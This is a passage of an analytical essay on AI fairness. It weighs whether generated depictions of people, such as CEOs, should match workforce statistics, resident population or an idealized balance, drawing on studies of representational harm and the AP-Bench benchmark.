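Even if depictions should match the facts, a developer has to choose which accurate statistic to use. About 10% of the CEOs of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, are women, compared with 33% of all American chief executives. The gap between these figures is about 23 percentage points, larger than the 17-point gap between 33% and an equal split. The developer also has to choose a country and a year.

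A defender can narrow the options with a rule, such as using the broadest population the prompt describes, in the user's country and the latest available year. "CEO" would then mean all chief executives, and "CEO of a global bank" a much smaller group. The rule is sensible, but people don't always use words as statistical agencies do. The workforce category includes people who run small firms, whereas someone who asks for a picture of a CEO may have a large corporation in mind. Participants in the study by Richter and colleagues guessed that 20% of CEOs were women, which is between the two figures.

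For many prompts, the rule gives no answer. Crime records count people arrested or convicted rather than actual thieves, and there are no population statistics for wizards. For ethnicity, people disagree about the categories themselves. GPT-4o answered only 54.6% of the factual questions about race correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because organisations define racial groups differently, although these questions also had four options instead of two.

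The practical argument about discretion has the same problem. A developer who can choose between 10% and 33% still has plenty of discretion. Publishing the rule and the source would remove most of it, but a published equal split is just as easy to check and needs no labour survey. Ease of checking is therefore a good reason to have a public target, but gives little reason to prefer workforce statistics. Mark Dalton raised a related difficulty in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, arguing that the Pentagon, in requiring "model objectivity", underestimated how hard objectivity is to define and measure.

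### What a true frequency leaves out

Suppose a developer solves these problems and the CEOs its system depicts match the right figure exactly. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that an accurate statistical belief about a group can still be flawed. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far one can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. Someone who believes a statistic also has an implicit view of the circumstances in which it would hold, which Munton calls its modal profile. If that view is wrong, the person will reason badly from an accurate statistic.

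Two people may both know that 33% of American chief executives are women but disagree about why. One thinks the figure depends on how companies recruit and promote, and would expect it to change if those practices did. The other thinks it reflects something fixed about women, and expects much the same share in another country or in 50 years. They can't both be right, but pictures in which 33% of the CEOs are women fit both views equally well. A true frequency can also mislead people about individuals. A visitor who has learned that most executives are men may mistake the woman at the head of the table for an assistant, although her seat is much better evidence of her job than the statistic is.

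A defender of accuracy can reply that Munton's point applies to all accurate statistics, including the census, and is no reason to falsify them. An equal split wouldn't correct mistaken beliefs about causes, and it might add mistaken beliefs about the numbers. So her argument doesn't establish that an ideal is a better target, but it does undermine the assumption that accurate proportions protect viewers from error.

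Developers who want users to understand who runs American companies can do this better through a language model's factual answers than through the gender of its invented characters. When a user asks, the model can give the share of CEOs who are women, the year and kinds of company that figure covers, and what researchers know about the causes. A picture of one CEO can't convey any of that, whichever distribution the CEO's gender was drawn from.

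## An idealized balance as the target

Discrimination has helped determine who holds many jobs today, so a system that depicts the workforce accurately also depicts the results of discrimination. Many researchers think it is acceptable for developers to aim for a different balance. They argue that depictions shape what people believe about a job and whether they can imagine themselves in it, so a system that repeatedly reproduces the present make-up of these jobs helps to entrench it.

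The argument gives developers permission to depart from the workforce figures without telling them how far to go.

### Representational harm

The idea of representational harm owes much to Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute. She discussed it in a 2017 keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said that a system causes this harm when it reinforces a group's subordination, even if it withholds nothing from the group's members. Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach set out the idea the same year in *The Problem With Bias*. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on that paper and describes representational harm as harm to a group's social standing, which affects all of its members.

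Some of the standard examples are insults. Google Photos once labelled Black people as gorillas, which was clearly wrong whatever the target distribution. A long run of pictures of male CEOs is a harder case, because each picture is unobjectionable on its own.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasure more exactly. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike, as different from other people, and as authentic members only if they have some trait. Demeaning disempowers a group by marking it as different, for instance by calling its members deviant. Erasure flattens socially important differences, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists. All three count as harmful because they entrench social hierarchies.

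One story about a male CEO does none of these things. Corvi and colleagues study particular outputs, and they say their framework would need adaptation to cover distributions. The obvious adaptation is to ask what a whole set of outputs conveys. If every nurse in the set is a woman, the set comes close to stereotyping, because it makes being a woman look like part of being a nurse. A set in which a third of the CEOs are women is much harder to call stereotyping.

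Corvi and colleagues also hold that a system entrenches a hierarchy as soon as it reproduces a representation involving that hierarchy, before anyone's beliefs change. On that definition, showing entrenchment requires no experiment. But someone who doubts that pictures of male CEOs do any damage will want to know what effects the pictures have had. Corvi and colleagues treat changes in belief as a further effect, which researchers can test for.

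### Whether images change beliefs

The classic experiment predates image generators. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson asked American crowd-workers what percentage of people in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of image search results for an occupation, in which they had altered the mix of men and women, and asked again. To help disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, growth and typical education.

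The images had a small effect. With all shares written as fractions, the fitted equation was

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the images.

Kay and colleagues summarize this as a shift of about 7%, which is the predicted difference, in percentage points, between seeing only women and seeing only men. For someone who first guessed that 20% of CEOs were women, the equation predicts a second guess of 23.5% after a page of men and 30.5% after a page of women. Even the page of men raises the guess because second answers tended to drift towards the middle. Raising the share of women in the images from 33% to 50% would move the guess by only 1.2 points, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 2 points based on the standard error.

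Participants answered on the very next page, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or changes what anyone does. That is a serious gap because the harm Crawford described is slow. Packt Hub, summarizing her keynote, calls it a long-term process that affects attitudes and beliefs and is hard to track. Kay and colleagues address the gap with cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television and other media shapes people's picture of reality. Small effects might add up over thousands of images, but they might also level off quickly or fade between viewings, and an experiment with a single exposure can't show which happens. The result also may not carry over to AI, because people may take search results as a sample of real workers but discount a picture they know a machine invented.

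The experiment didn't test aspirations. Nobody asked participants whether they could see themselves in the job, although this is the benefit supporters of an ideal often have in mind.

In another part of the study, participants saw eight images and picked one to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. They were more likely to pick a person of the gender that predominates in the job, even after Kay and colleagues controlled for other people's ratings of how professional, competent or attractive the person in each image was. They also rated pages of results more highly when the gender mix leaned the same way. These preferences broadly match those Richter and colleagues found for AI images, and they create a practical problem for any ideal. If a generator offers two female engineers and two male ones but users mostly choose a man, the published pictures will still be mostly of men.

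The number of women is also only part of how a set of images depicts them. Many of the female construction workers in the search results were sexualized models who almost certainly did not work in construction. More generally, raters found images slightly less professional when the person's gender was not the usual one for the occupation, though it isn't clear whether the images or the raters caused this. A developer could reach 50% women by adding sexualized models without improving how women are depicted.

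### Injustice in the record

Accurate data can still record an unjust world. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and distinguish it from sampling and measurement errors. It arises when the world as it is conflicts with the values a model should encode. Their example is an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. They would leave the decision about what the search should show to a range of stakeholders, including the people the results affect.

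Injustice plausibly explains part of the make-up of the workforce, but it is hard to say how much. Zheng and colleagues adapt a model by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi in which people start with some innate potential, develop abilities, provide evidence of those abilities and then face a decision such as hiring. Differences between groups can arise as potential develops, when someone measures ability, or in the decision itself. A workforce survey records only the end result. Which of these differences are unfair also depends on the theory of justice. On some theories, every inequality for which people are not responsible is unfair, while on others some inequalities of talent and motivation are acceptable.

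This rules out the most natural ideal, the share of CEOs who would be women if nobody had ever faced discrimination, because no one knows that number. Crawford raised a similar worry about attempts to remove bias from a system, asking in her keynote "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" and whether today's world could serve as neutral after years of discrimination. Domino's *On Ingesting Kate Crawford's "The Trouble with Bias"* describes a talk the following March in which she asked of such corrections, "what are you resetting to?" Her questions make it hard to treat either the workforce figures or an equal split as a neutral baseline.

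### Three ideals

Most proposals for an ideal give equal weight to categories, give equal weight to persons, or deliberately over-represent some groups. The differences are easiest to see in a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B:

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Weight of one B member relative to one A member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Triple weight for members of B | 75% | 25% | 3 |
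| Equal categories | 50% | 50% | 9 |
| Equal categories, after splitting B into two | 33% | 67% | 18 |
| Equal categories, after splitting A into two | 67% | 33% | 4.5 |

An equal-categories target gives every group on a list the same share. The rule is simple and keeps small groups visible, but the result depends on who drew up the list. If a list has two groups and a statistical agency splits one of them in two, that group's combined share rises from 50% to 67%, even though the population is the same. With the eight American census categories, one Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander would count for about 300 times as much as one White resident.

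Under equal persons, each member of a population has the same weight, so each group receives its share of that population. Splitting a category in two doesn't change the total, because the new shares add up to the old one. But small groups almost disappear. About one in 500 characters would be a Pacific Islander, and most users would never see one.

Deliberate over-representation starts from population shares and raises some of them. Zheng and colleagues write one simple version as

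P(a) = ω(a) × p(a) / Σ ω(b) × p(b),

where p(a) is group a's population share, ω(a) is its weight, and the sum runs over all groups. The formula produces a target only after someone has decided which groups get extra weight, how much they get, and why. Evidence about harm might settle these questions in principle, but the existing evidence is far too thin. Kay and colleagues' equation gives no reason to prefer a weight of three to a weight of five.

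Under the formula, equal categories in the example over-represent B with a weight of nine, which comes entirely from B's size. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a small group may be privileged and a large one oppressed. Women are about half of the population, so an equal split gives them almost no extra weight, whatever their history. Anyone who wants to compensate for past injustice should therefore argue for particular weights rather than treat an equal split as compensation.

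### The case for resident population

Zheng and colleagues make the most careful case for one of these ideals. They argue that anyone who scores outputs against a target has to make four commitments, which they make as follows for a CEO in the United States:

1. What the target is for: judging how often different kinds of people appear as the main character, when the request is for an invented person in today's world.
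2. Whose representation counts: the residents of the United States.
3. How to divide the shares: each resident has equal weight.
4. How to measure the result: with official population figures, which is where the target of 49.8% women comes from.

The argument depends mostly on the second commitment. Zheng and colleagues reason that the prompt is for a person in a particular society, so it matters whether members of that society can appear in the role. "CEO" specifies the character's job, but the reference population is still the American public, not the people who run American companies. A developer who used the workforce as the target would be reproducing the outcome of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. That can be a legitimate aim, for instance in a simulation of the labour market, but someone has to adopt it openly and defend it.

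They call the choice of residents as the right group a premise that others may reject, and the phrase "in the United States" doesn't logically require it. Residents include children, who cannot be chief executives, so one could propose adults or qualified people instead. Using all adults would hardly change the figure for gender, but using qualified people might change it a lot and would bring back the question of who had the chance to qualify. A bigger difficulty is that many users just ask for "a CEO" without naming a country. The developer must then choose between the user's country, the speakers of the user's language and the whole world, which give similar targets for gender but very different ones for ethnicity.

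Still, Zheng and colleagues give a reason for choosing the census, which is more than most audits do for the standard they use.

Their benchmark, AP-Bench, shows how much depends on this choice. It contains 51,840 short stories and character sketches by six models, covering six roles in 12 places. For the main results, the prompts told the models to state each character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without saying what these should be, so the results don't describe what models do when left alone. Zheng and colleagues scored the last three traits with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

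JSD(q, P) = ½ Σ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/m(a)],

where q is the output distribution, P is the target and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606 against resident population. Chance alone would have produced at most about 0.033, so all six were far from the target. Zheng and colleagues then scored the same outputs against equal categories. The overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07 because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For a given role, place and trait, the score moved by between 0.279 and 0.355 on average, depending on the model. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8% and 40% of the results would have switched between pass and fail. The model furthest from the target also changed, from Qwen3.7-Max under resident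 population to Claude Sonnet 5 under equal categories.

The outputs came closest to a blend of the two targets, with roughly 60% to 70% of the weight on equal categories. Nobody has defended that blend as an ideal, and the fit doesn't justify it. An auditor who chose a target because models already nearly match it would just be approving their current outputs.

For gender, the important choice is whether to compare the models' output with residents or with the workforce. In American stories written without demographic instructions, switching to workforce figures raised the models' average gender scores by 0.03 to 0.06. Scores for individual roles changed by 0.14 to 0.17 on average.

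### Hiding inequality and erasing difference

One worry is that idealized images hide real inequality. People who see as many female CEOs as male ones may conclude that companies have solved the problem. Supporters of an ideal cannot easily dismiss this, because their argument assumes that depictions change beliefs. Kay and colleagues measured a change in people's estimates of the real workforce, and such a change makes estimates worse if it moves them away from the true figure. Their participants' first guesses were already fairly accurate across occupations, so there was often little to correct. CEOs may be an exception, because the Americans whom Richter and colleagues surveyed underestimated the share of women, and balanced images would probably bring their estimates closer to the truth.

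A better reply separates the belief that a woman running a company is nothing unusual from beliefs about how many companies women run. Someone can learn the first from pictures and still learn from a newspaper that women run a third of companies. If balanced images mainly affect the first belief, they could do good without misleading anyone about the labour market. This is plausible, but Kay and colleagues' experiment doesn't support it, because they asked only about the second.

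An ideal can also erase differences that matter. Katzman and colleagues discuss software that tags photographs with descriptions. Forcing it to describe Black and White football players in similar terms would reduce stereotyping, but could also deny the role race plays in their lives. The same might be true of stories in which every group appears equally often in every job and nobody's background makes any difference.

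However, it is easy to use the word "erasure" loosely. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who alleges erasure should say what has lost emphasis, what information the output ought to reflect, and which alternative would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. Suppose a critic complains that a system erases women's work by making half of its nurses men. The charge makes sense for an illustrated history of hospitals, because readers expect the pictures to reflect the historical record and could see a better alternative. It is weaker for an invented nurse, because the critic would first have to explain why that nurse should reflect the workforce.

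The same test helps with the near-absence of small groups under equal persons. Here the critic can propose a clear alternative, a guaranteed minimum share for each group. Zheng and colleagues reply that a minimum is not yet a target, because someone still has to choose the groups, set the level and decide whose shares to reduce. That is true, but a developer could make those choices and publish them. A modest minimum seems a reasonable compromise for traits with many small categories, and it avoids the extreme weights that equal categories produce.

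### Letting users choose

The objection that an ideal imposes the developer's values applies to every target, but it is especially strong when one company's ideal affects millions of people who never asked for it. Letting users choose the target would seem to answer this objection. *Who Defines Fairness?* describes a system that rewrites prompts to match a chosen target and logs the target, its sources and a confidence score, so that an auditor can compare the result with what the user requested.

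The method works fairly well. Before the change, 69% of the people in images of high-status occupations had the second-lightest of six skin types, and under 2% had either of the two darkest. With an even spread as the target, these figures became 27% and 30%. But the outputs still need to be measured, because a method can badly overshoot its target. In the same test, an older method called EntiGen gave dark skin to 78% of the people in those occupations when the target was a third. This is probably because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect while asking for light skin has almost none.

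User choice has limits because the system divides a batch of images among groups and rounds to whole numbers. If a user set a target of 33% women and requested a single picture, the system would always produce a man. A developer could have the system choose the gender at random instead, but then the target would hold only across many requests.

Most users will also keep the default. For "a person suspected of a crime", the developers chose an even spread of skin tones, on the grounds that arrest records reflect how the police operate. That decision is sensible, but they made it before anyone used the system.

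Disclosure is the more useful reply because it lets critics dispute the ideal itself. But it has to cover results as well as intentions. When Zheng and colleagues tested one model with matched prompts in two languages, women were 68% of the characters in English and 43% in Chinese. A company that published only its target, or only its English results, would leave its Chinese-language users badly informed.
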